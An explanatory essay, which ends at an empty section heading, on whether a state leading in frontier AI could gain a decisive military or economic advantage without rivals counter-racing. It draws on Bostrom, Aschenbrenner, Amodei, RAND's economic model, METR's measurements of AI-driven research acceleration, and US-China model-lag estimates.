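# Can a Lead in Frontier AI Bring Decisive Advantage Without Provoking Counter-Racing?

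## What is a decisive lead, and what is counter-racing?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, released or not. A few companies build them. Most of the leading companies are in the United States and the rest are mainly in China, and both governments see these systems as a source of economic and military power. Some strategists and AI executives argue that a state that got far enough ahead could dominate every other state, perhaps permanently. Critics answer that rivals usually respond, whether by building up their own strength, looking for allies or attacking, and that the leader may end up less safe than it was before it pulled ahead.

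Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as skilled humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all of those tasks. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that produces better systems, which then do that research faster. "Leader" here means the state ahead in frontier AI, and "follower" means the rival behind it.

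### The claim under test

The usual term for a decisive lead, "decisive strategic advantage", comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *Superintelligence* (2014) defines it as a lead, in technology and other things, large enough to permit "complete world domination". That is a very high standard, and the technology needed to meet it changes over time. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that a technology good enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now. It adds that domination may take much more than threatening destruction, because the dominant state may also need to be safe from attack.

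For a state to reach that position through AI, four things have to happen:

1. The state gets ahead in frontier AI.
2. Its lead lasts or grows, instead of shrinking as others copy it.
3. The lead turns into military or economic power that rivals cannot resist.
4. All of this happens before rivals can respond effectively.

Each step can fail even if the others succeed. A country might keep a comfortable lead in AI models for a decade without getting a weapon from it that threatens its rival's army. Or it might get the weapon a year too late. Advocates often argue as if proving one step proved the rest, which Mateusz criticizes at length in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis. Mateusz separates three claims: that such AI is possible at all, that the United States could build it soon enough to justify the cost, and that racing for it is still the best bet once China reacts.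 According to the post, people mostly debate whether to race and take the other claims for granted.

### Who makes the claim, and with what conditions

Bostrom's version is the most conditional. It hangs on how long AI takes to go from roughly human level to far beyond it, a period he calls the takeoff. He writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

Here I is the system's intelligence, O is "optimization power" (the skilled effort going into improving it) and R is "recalcitrance" (how hard the next improvement is). At first O comes mostly from human engineers. Bostrom's crossover point is when the system starts to contribute more than everyone else combined, and from then on every gain in I also raises O. If the takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly complete it before a second project begins its own. If it lasts many years or decades,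 several projects could go through it at the same time, with none of them ever overwhelmingly ahead.

Bostrom gives an example of the intermediate case, in which the takeoff lasts a year, with nine months to the crossover and three more to strong superintelligence. If one project starts six months before the next, the leader has strong superintelligence at month twelve, while the follower does not reach even the crossover until month fifteen. Bostrom thinks this would give the leader a decisive strategic advantage.

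The lead in this example stays at six months, but the difference in capability it represents changes. The follower reaches strong superintelligence in month eighteen, so the leader has to do something irreversible between months twelve and eighteen. Bostrom says it would disable the competing projects. Otherwise, the example describes two superintelligent powers, one of which reached that level six months earlier.

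He treated all of this as uncertain. He thought a fast or medium takeoff was more likely than a slow one but did not rule out a slow one. He noted that followers can erode a lead by imitating the leader, although a follower that falls too far behind may be unable to use what it copies. He looked at six strategic technologies of the twentieth century and found that the second superpower to acquire each one trailed the first by between about one month, for putting a person in space, and about sixty months, for missiles carrying several independently aimed warheads. A fast takeoff would be over before gaps of that size closed, while a slow one would leave followers time to catch up.

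Early critics mostly disputed the idea that one project could get far ahead of the rest. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, admired Bostrom's book but thought it "hardly settles the issue", and collected three objections. The economist Robin Hanson argued that innovation is spread across so many people and places that no single project could improve vastly faster than the rest of the world. The researcher Katja Grace found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology progress faster, whereas Bostrom's feedback loop assumes that more effort brings more progress. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, suspected that research might hit a wall of complexity. His view has since changed, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes him giving a 95% confidence interval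 of 5 to 20 years for the arrival of superhuman intelligence.

Ten years after Bostrom's book, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, applied its abstract argument to the United States and China. *Situational Awareness* (2024) predicts that AI will automate AI research soon after AGI arrives, and that superintelligence will then compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with technology 20 to 30 years more advanced destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 dead, and he estimates that Iraq lost 20,000 to 50,000. He argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive.

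If each year brings a decade of progress at the old pace, a lead of two or three years is worth twenty or thirty. But that conclusion depends on the rate of progress, and the Gulf War is no evidence for that rate. It also provides little evidence about timing. Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no programme that could have closed the gap, so the war shows what a large lead does to an opponent who cannot answer it. The dispute is over whether China would be such an opponent.

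Aschenbrenner expects an all-out Chinese effort to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms", and tremendous incentives for first strikes, at least initially. He thinks the leader's advantage would probably extend even to destroying a rival's nuclear forces, though he writes that nobody knows the limits of science or the frictions that could slow it down. His best-known line, that a lead of "mere months" could be decisive, applies only if there is a rapid intelligence explosion, and even then he calls it only plausible. He wants a lead of about two years, which he thinks would let the United States slow down for safety when it needed to and offer China a deal once the outcome was clear.

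The third statement, from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is milder. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), his "current guess" is that a coalition of democracies should seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one". If that and much else goes well, the democracies "may be able to" turn it into a durable advantage, an "eternal 1991" in which they keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union fell. He adds that this will be very difficult. Amodei's company would supply such a coalition, which is a reason to read the proposal with some care.

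Amodei's "powerful AI" is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies, each working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Bostrom's worked example requires strong superintelligence. If Amodei is right that a less advanced system would be enough, the question will arise sooner.

### How later versions repeat or weaken it

By late 2024 the claim had reached Washington. The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Mateusz warns that such a program could start the race it was meant to win.

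Amadori and colleagues call the strongest version of the decisive-lead view the "dominance doctrine", which holds that once AI does most AI research, any gap between the leader and the others can only grow, so even a small early lead becomes insurmountable. They describe this view without endorsing it. They cite an Anthropic pitch deck in which the company predicted that those training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would afterwards be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". Amodei's public wording was more careful. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he warns of a "runaway advantage" in which the leader "may be able to increase their lead", and worries most that an authoritarian state might gain it first. He also doubts that nuclear deterrence would hold against such a power, but says he isn't claiming that the risks he describes are certain or even likely.

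*My Takeaways From AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the widely read AI scenario *AI 2027*, restates the point more bluntly by comparing superintelligence to the first nuclear weapons. It argues that if Russia heard that America would have the bomb next year, it would have to either surrender or try some desperate gambit to destroy the American programme. The Soviet Union instead built its own bomb, four years after the Americans. This doesn't refute the post, because four years might be far too slow in an intelligence explosion, but it does show that the post leaves out a third response, which is to build the same weapon.

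The most useful weaker definition comes from *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026), published by the research organisation RAND. It drops the requirement of world domination and asks when an early lead in AGI becomes a lasting economic one. A decisive economic advantage is a lead that reinforces itself until the follower can no longer restore the balance. RAND treats this as one of two possible outcomes; the other is a temporary gain that fades. Unlike the other definitions, this one doesn't require the leader's models to stay ahead. The author's summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, tracks AI capabilities, their use across the economy, and computing infrastructure separately. It argues that a follower could match the leader's models and still fall further behind in economic use and infrastructure.

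Many people reject the claim altogether, for largely unrelated reasons. Amadori and colleagues describe one camp that agrees superintelligence may come soon but expects humans to lose control of it, in which case no state wins. Another camp expects AI to take over much human work without ever giving one country the means to overpower the rest.

### Ahead, able to dominate, and willing to

A lead is how far one programme is ahead of another. Even a large lead does not guarantee that a state can dominate another, or control what it does. Mateusz cites Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but met "abject failure". That phrase is a little too strong, because American forces toppled the governments in Kabul and Baghdad within weeks. But settling who ruled afterwards, which is closer to what "domination" means, would have taken more sacrifice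 than Americans would accept. The other example is North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose people have Stone Age tools and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker, as Mateusz partly admits, because no modern state has much to gain there.

A state with a decisive lead might not be willing to use it. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, used "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the top, and in *Superintelligence* he asks whether a state able to create one would do so. The United States may have been in that position between 1945 and 1949. It did not attempt conquest, but in 1946 it tried a gentler route with the Baruch plan, which would have ended the American monopoly and put nuclear technology under an international agency whose decisions no great power could veto. Stalin rejected the plan because he saw that the Soviet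 Union and its allies could easily be outvoted. Bostrom thinks the toll of conquest by nuclear war would have been "almost unthinkably large", and he lists other reasons for restraint. States seldom risk everything they have for a chance of getting more. Leaders hesitate before acts that are irreversible and without precedent. Conspirators also have to fear one another. If sixty people out of a hundred can seize power and shut out the rest, thirty-five of the sixty can then do the same to the other twenty-five.

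He also thinks better technology would weaken some of these constraints. A state that could disarm all the others at the press of a button, without hurting anyone, would be much more tempted than Truman was. In any case, a follower can take little comfort from the leader's restraint, because it has to plan for what the leader could do and may learn what the leader has decided only when it is too late to respond.

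### Racing, allying and attacking

In political science, balancing means acting to offset another state's power. A state balances internally by building up its own strength and externally by working with allies. Counter-racing is a kind of internal balancing in which the follower speeds up its own AI programme because of the leader's progress. A country that builds data centres to make its factories more productive is competing, but it is counter-racing only if it would have built fewer, or built them later, had the leader been less advanced. Stealing the leader's algorithms also counts if the follower uses them to speed up its own work.

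A follower can also launch a preventive attack to stop the leader from becoming stronger later. The attack can be open, such as a missile strike on a data centre, or covert, such as sabotage of one. Bostrom expected powerful states to consider such attacks. He wrote that a state that could not acquire a foreign project by theft, bribery or threats might destroy it, especially if the host country had no effective deterrent.

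These responses require different things of the follower. Counter-racing takes chips, electricity, researchers and time. Allies can pool money or withhold supplies, but they have to agree first. An attack requires no AI programme. A lead big enough to make racing hopeless could therefore make attack more attractive, and a leader that looked only for signs of a race might wrongly conclude that it had not provoked a response.

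The two states that matter most are the United States and China. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) singles them out among the leading AI powers and predicts that the race between them will intensify, and Amodei ranks China second only to the United States in AI capability. Calling either state "the leader" or "the follower" is shorthand, because companies build the systems while states do most of the balancing. Companies have the researchers, the models and much of the computing power. Governments have the armies and spy agencies, and only they can ban chip exports or sign an alliance. Bostrom expected governments to nationalise any project they thought close to takeoff, much as the US military controlled the scientists who built the atomic bomb. Until a government takes that kind of control, private firms hold its national lead, and their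 security is part of its defence. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that China could easily infiltrate the American firms.

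## Can an early lead in AI grow instead of fading?

Leads in technology usually shrink, because copying is easier than inventing, but some grow for a very long time first. In 1800, income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali. Today it is about 25 times higher, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026). The benefits of the Industrial Revolution eventually reached Mali, but by then Britain had moved much further ahead.

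A leader in AI might pull away similarly through any of three feedback loops. Its AI systems could help build better ones. Wide use of AI could yield data and experience that improve the systems, which would then find more uses. And the leader could spend its extra income on more chips and data centres than the follower can afford. Imitation, the follower's own investment and a shortage of new profitable uses for the leader all work against these loops. The economist Tobias Sytsma built the RAND model of decisive economic advantage to find out when the loops outweigh these forces.

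### The model

Sytsma starts from a world in which AI can replace human labour in any task and works reliably. There are two economies, a leader and a follower, and three gaps between them. The technology gap, x, is how much more productive the leader's technology is. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work its economy gets out of AI. The hardware gap, h, covers chips, data centres and the power to run them. All three are logarithms, so a gap of 0 means the two economies are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change over time as follows:

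dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They last 3 to 24 months and then fade, after which the outcome depends on the other terms.

| Symbol | What it measures | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| λx | How the technology gap changes by itself | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | How the deployment gap changes by itself | −0.36 to −0.09 |
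| λh | How the hardware gap changes by itself | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much the leader learns from using AI | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology increases use | 0 to 1 |
| μ | How much extra income goes into hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How hard a hardware shortage holds back use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

λx matters most. When it is negative, the follower catches up by copying, and a value of −0.14 halves the technology gap about every five years. When it is positive, the leader's better AI helps it to improve faster than the follower, so the gap feeds itself. That is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion.

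The first equation uses a "min" because an economy learns only from the AI it runs, and hardware limits how much it can run. The last term of the second equation is zero while the leader has enough hardware, and it pulls the deployment gap back once that gap exceeds the hardware gap.

In the third equation, y is the income gap, which depends on technology, deployment and ordinary capital such as factories. If investment responds quickly and capital costs the same in both economies, y is x + z. Slow investment delays the gap but can't prevent it.

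### Pulling away without an intelligence explosion

Suppose that hardware is plentiful, the head start is over and λx is negative. The gaps still grow if

β·ρ > λx·λz

The left side is the loop between learning and use, and the right side is the two forces that close the gaps. If λx and λz are both −0.2, each gap would shrink by about 20% a year without gains from the other. If the two gaps also start out equal, they grow when β and ρ are both above 0.2 and shrink when both are below it. At 0.3, each gap loses 20% a year and gains 30% from the other, so both grow at about 10% a year. At 0.1, each gains only 10%, so both shrink at about 10% a year.

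Because the gaps are logarithms, the ratios between the two economies can change a lot. If a leader starts 10% ahead in both technology and deployment, then after twenty years in the growing case it will have about twice the follower's level of each. With fast investment, it will also have about four times the follower's income. In the shrinking case, its lead will have fallen to about 1%.

Plentiful hardware is a generous assumption, since a country that uses much more AI needs many more chips. When hardware is the limit, the leader has to use its income to buy more hardware, which allows more use, which improves the technology. With fast investment, the gaps grow if β·μ > λx·(λh + μ). If β stays at 0.3 and λx at −0.2, and the hardware gap also shrinks at 20% a year by itself (λh = −0.2), the leader pulls away only if μ is above 0.08. On RAND's scale, that means putting roughly an extra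 8% of GDP a year into AI infrastructure, close to the 10% that Sytsma treats as wartime mobilisation. If μ is 0.05, a lead that would grow at 10% a year with unlimited hardware shrinks at 5% a year instead.

### What 4,000 simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma drew them at random from the ranges in the table. He ran the model 500 times for each combination of four head starts (3, 6, 12 and 24 months) and two speeds of investment, for a total of 4,000 runs. Each run simulated twenty years.

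About 21% of the runs were stable, meaning the economies moved back towards parity. In about 51%, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's within the twenty years. A gap that wide would make it almost impossible for the follower to catch up by spending. If the leader put a tenth of its income into hardware each year, the follower would need ten years of its entire GDP to match one year of the leader's investment.

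The length of the head start made little difference to whether the economies diverged, but it affected how far. With fast investment, a 3-month head start led to a hundredfold gap in 46% of runs, and a 24-month head start did so in 62%. So in this model a short lead can be enough to make the economies diverge, provided the loops are already strong.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 1,942 (96%) had a positive λx. Another 80 got there mainly by turning income into hardware. Only two got there through the loop between learning and use alone, because growing use nearly always ran into a hardware shortage first. The condition β·ρ > λx·λz shows that a lead can grow without an intelligence explosion, but not that it will grow a hundredfold in twenty years.

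### How much of this is built in

RAND warns against treating the results as forecasts, so the 51% should not be read as the chance that an AI leader ends up dominant. The way Sytsma chose the parameters shows why.

He drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about 62.5% of the 4,000 runs, or roughly 2,500. In those runs the leader's technology was self-reinforcing from the first day, and roughly 78% of them reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, only about 5% did, and more than half moved back towards parity. Someone who put the chance of a positive λx at one in ten, and kept everything else the same, would get a hundredfold gap in about 13% of runs instead of 51%.

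The upper limit of 0.50 also comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma started from an estimate that AI software now doubles in efficiency about every six months, and assumed that automating AI research would make this four times as fast. He then assumed that half of this progress counts towards the technology gap, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the speed-up after the follower has copied what it can. The quarter is a guess, and how much the leader keeps is the question in dispute. The calculation also assumes that only the leader automates its research, and the model then keeps λx constant for twenty years. A follower that automated its own research three years later would break that assumption.

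"Divergent" also covers some mild outcomes. About 28% of all runs count as divergent without reaching the hundredfold mark, and in these the leader's income after twenty years was on average only about 30% higher than the follower's. Many income gaps between rich countries today are larger than that. Some of these gaps might become enormous later, but twenty years gives a rival a long time to respond.

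In the basic model, the follower copies and invests at fixed rates however far behind it falls. It never starts a crash programme or finds an ally. Sytsma notes that if catching up got easier as the gap widened, the gap would become very large but would not grow without limit.

### When the follower fights back

RAND does test two responses, both starting once the leader has five times the follower's income. "Full-stack denial" restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and slows its research and its hardware investment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets through standards, purchasing rules and similar barriers. The results, for runs that would otherwise have reached a hundredfold gap, were:

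| Response | Prevented, λx positive | Prevented, λx negative |
|---|---|---|
| Denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even strong denial usually achieved only a short delay against self-reinforcing technology, 1.3 years on average. Acting earlier helped, and strong denial near the beginning prevented about a quarter of these cases.

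The 11.5% partly reflects how weak the simulated response was, as well as how hard an intelligence explosion is to stop. Strong denial lowers λx by only 0.06, in a model where λx can be as high as 0.50, so in most of the explosive runs the technology gap continued to drive its own growth even under strong denial. A follower that stole the leader's best models every few months might lower λx by far more, but Sytsma did not simulate that.

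The 92.8% figure has a different problem. The model requires the follower, by then five times poorer, to impose restrictions on the leader, whereas today the leader's side restricts advanced chips. A follower that made a part nobody else could make might manage it, but it is hard to see how most others could come close to "strong" denial.

### How much AI research AI does now

So most of RAND's result depends on whether λx is positive. Nobody has measured λx, but several organisations have gathered relevant evidence by measuring how much AI speeds up research inside the companies that build it.

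The most detailed attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, had staff work at Anthropic for eleven weeks, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of a broad index of AI capability, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR tentatively guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year.

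Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is met when AI roughly doubles the pace of progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed that threshold.

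OpenAI's numbers support the same conclusion but are patchier. In September, *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that OpenAI had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. A November sequel, also titled *Research acceleration* (2026), reported that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex jobs writing the code that runs finished models. People still set OpenAI's research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

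The length of task that AI can handle is also rising quickly. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that this length, measured by how long the work takes skilled humans, doubles about every 3.6 months. The best public models now succeed half the time on tasks of up to 27 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation, though the task lengths themselves could be off by a factor of more than two. Research judgment lags behind. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

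This is strong evidence that AI now speeds up AI research, but weaker evidence of a loop that keeps accelerating. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) splits the loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, more labour adds to the total research effort, and more effort produces better AI. Davidson thinks METR's report shows that the first link is much stronger than he had believed. The loop might fail at the second link, because researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and even a million brilliant AI researchers would learn very little without chips. He argues that Anthropic's doubling rules out a shortage of computing power that limits progress immediately, but not one that limits it later, and he calls an intelligence explosion "far from inevitable".

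Even that may credit AI with too much. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points out that a company with more productive researchers has every reason to give them more computing power for experiments. He uses a formula in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

With computing power fixed, the company needs about 3.5 times as much research labour to double its pace, but only twice as much if computing power also doubles. After allowing for the extra computing power, Tadepalli estimates that AI itself accounts for less than half of the speed-up. METR had ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation, but the computing power used for experiments is a separate input. If Tadepalli is right, the doubling is also weaker evidence on whether AI labour can drive progress without more chips.

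The evidence has a further gap when applied to a contest between two states, because METR compared one company with its own past, while λx concerns the difference between two sides. If the follower's AI speeds up its research just as much, both sides move faster and the leader may still be the same number of months ahead. λx is positive only if the leader's AI helps the leader more than copying and the follower's own AI together help the follower.

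### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson had earlier examined how such loops would affect whole economies. He considered only growth and set aside military intervention.

In ordinary exponential growth, two countries growing at the same percentage rate keep the same relative size for ever. Davidson thinks AGI could change this, because a country could invest its output in making more AI workers and robots, which would make more output. The growth rate itself would then rise with the size of the economy. He illustrates this with the formula

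Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − k·Y0·t)

where Y0 is the country's starting output and k is a constant. An economy twice as large grows twice as fast. By the time the larger of two such economies has grown tenfold, the smaller has grown by only about 80%, and a ratio of 2 to 1 has become 11 to 1.

Whether growth will do anything like this is disputed, and Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed it up significantly. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) gives the terms of a wager on whether American GDP per person will grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. The economist Benjamin Moll and one other person have staked $240,000 that it won't, against $60,000 from three people betting that it will. At those odds, the three need only think the chance is better than one in five for the bet to be worth taking.

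Davidson finds that a country needs more than explosive growth to outgrow the rest of the world. It also needs more than half of world output, because otherwise the other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter, or over half if its allies are included. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Davidson calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The leading country must also be willing to give up some output for a while, because no country can make advanced chips alone.

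The objection he finds most convincing is that technology spreads. Japan and China grew much faster than the United States for decades by adopting what others had invented. AGI might make this worse for the leader. If American companies have the best AI and German companies have factories and skilled workers, both profit most by using the AI in the German factories, where it will show German workers how to build better robots. Germany then has the robots and the machines that will make the next generation of them. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its companies from making some of the most lucrative sales in history, while Chinese competitors offered to take their place.

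Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is an American-led bloc extending its chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian states. The leader would therefore have to hold other countries back deliberately rather than rely on compound growth from its early lead, and those countries would probably notice.

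### Secrecy as a substitute for a sudden jump

A leader might not need explosive growth if it could keep its discoveries to itself. RAND cites Daniel Kokotajlo, who argued in 2019 that gradual progress could produce a decisive advantage. He believed that several times in the past three centuries, the strongest state could have conquered the whole world as it was thirty years earlier. By the arithmetic Aschenbrenner later used, the lead needed would fall from thirty years to three if progress were ten times as fast, and to about four months if it were a hundred times as fast.

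Kokotajlo then explained how a project could build up such a lead even if the rest of the world together made far more discoveries. Every project can use all published discoveries, plus its own secret ones, so a leader that makes secret discoveries slightly faster than any single rival will keep extending its lead. But a secretive project still has to buy chips and electricity, and in a booming economy, rivals that sell their inventions will soon have much more money to buy them with. Kokotajlo accepted that this was a serious problem and suggested that a government could overcome it by taxing the whole economy to fund a secret project. He later wrote that his original argument had contained a big mistake, so it is best treated as an account of how a gradual lead might grow, not as evidence that one is likely to.

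Secrets may be easier to keep when AI does more of the research. Industrial secrets have usually leaked because so many people knew them. A commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* expects leaks and spying to fall sharply once AI systems do all the research, since no human would then hold the sensitive knowledge and no human spy could join the team. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the rest of the world if it entered an intelligence explosion years, or perhaps months, before the others, provided they neither attacked it nor cut off its trade.

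## How quickly can a rival catch up?

In 2026 measurements, China's best AI models were between two and eight months behind the best American ones, similar to the six-month gap in Bostrom's worked example. Whether this gap matters depends on how fast the follower can close it and how fast the leader is moving in the meantime.

Most of these measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. A model's weights are the numbers it learns during training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, whereas a company with a closed model keeps the weights private and sells access. The best open-weight models are Chinese and the best closed ones are American, so the gap between the two kinds is a rough stand-in for the gap between the countries.

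### The lag in late 2026

The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that on 3 December the best Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models. It scored 337 on an index designed for comparing models over time. The first publicly available closed model to score at least that high, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, had done so 93 days earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had since reached 368.

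That lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open-weight model comes out. Even 64 days may overstate the lag that matters in a contest between states, because Willison (2026) reports in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot was already selling access to the model on 23 October. Counting from then gives 52 days. Willison also notes that, on another index, Kimi ranked ahead of Fable 5.1 and behind only one closed model at launch.

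The research group Epoch AI found a longer lag in cybersecurity, a skill with military uses. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an index that combines several cybersecurity tests. The top open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160. Mantell and Stewart (2026) explain in *The Epoch Brief* that this score falls between those of two OpenAI models, GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). That put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind in October, when the best closed models had reached 171. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, and a small error could move the estimated lag by weeks.

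Several other groups have measured the gap. Epoch AI also tracks general capability. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing body, published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* in July 2026. Its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI), covered cybersecurity in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an earlier CAISI test.

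| Source | Chinese model | Skill | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, 2026 average | General | 4 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | 6 |
| Digital Watch | DeepSeek V4 | General | 8 |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | Cybersecurity | 4–7 |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 |

The estimates differ on whether China is further behind in cybersecurity than in general. Epoch's numbers suggest that it is, and CAISI's suggest the opposite. They also differ on individual models. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind, while its developer admitted to a gap of three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

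Some of the disagreement comes from which tests are used. Developers can train on public tests, deliberately or by accident, which makes a model look better than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. CAISI also found a wider gap for GLM-5.2 on a private test. The model scored 75% on a well-known public coding test, against 81% to 90% for three American models, but 42% against 61% to 80% on a private test that involves rewriting programs in a different programming language. The three-month figure is therefore probably too short, at least for work unlike the public tests.

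### Models that nobody has released

All of these estimates start from release dates, but a company can use a model internally for months before selling it. Raschka mentions this problem, and a simple formula shows its effect:

true lag = measured lag + leader's delay − follower's delay

The measured lag is the time between two companies' releases, while the true lag is the time between their finishing the models. If a Chinese company releases its model three months after an American one, but the American company had waited four months to release and the Chinese company only one, the true lag is six months. Outsiders rarely know how long either company waited. A company whose model had become very good at AI research might also have the strongest reasons to keep it private, and the measured lag would then look small just as the true lag was growing.

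### Routes to catching up

The easiest way to catch up is to read what the leader publishes. This works almost at once, but the leader chooses what to publish, and in *Against racing to AGI* (2025), the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect a race to make developers more secretive. Openness now favours the leader in one respect, because American companies can download and study the weights of Kimi and GLM, while Chinese companies can't do the same with Claude or GPT.

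Researchers also know things that never appear in a paper, such as which experiments failed. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that researchers still move between leading companies and countries. But hiring one takes months, and governments can restrict it.

Distillation is more direct. The follower asks the leader's model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) published a report finding that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. The report also recommends penalties for illicit extraction, so it isn't a neutral source.

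Better evidence may come soon, because the United States is trying to stop distillation. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes American moves in November against distillation, smuggled Nvidia chips, and Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that China's lag could grow to as much as nine months. If that forecast comes true, it will suggest that China was keeping up partly through access that the United States could take away. But because the moves target all three at once, a longer lag won't show how much was due to distillation and how much to chips.

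Distillation also requires access to the model being copied. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers could gain a lasting advantage by training directly on feedback from their users, which a rival can't collect by querying their models.

Theft has no such limit, since a spy service that stole the weights of an unreleased model would bring its country level with the leader overnight. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level security scale on which only the top level can withstand a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think it very unlikely that the companies could reach four or five within months. But the leader would keep improving its model while the thief worked out how to run and improve the stolen one. AI could increasingly help the thief do this.

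Finally, the follower can make the same discoveries itself, and knowing that something is possible helps it skip some of the dead ends. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Brundage and a co-author, who argue that extra computing power and data bring diminishing returns, so catching up with the frontier is easier than advancing it. Followers have caught up quickly before. By the scores in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 roughly matched OpenAI's GPT-4o in December 2024, about seven months after GPT-4o came out. But the scores don't show how much of a model its developer discovered and how much it copied.

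### What takes years to build

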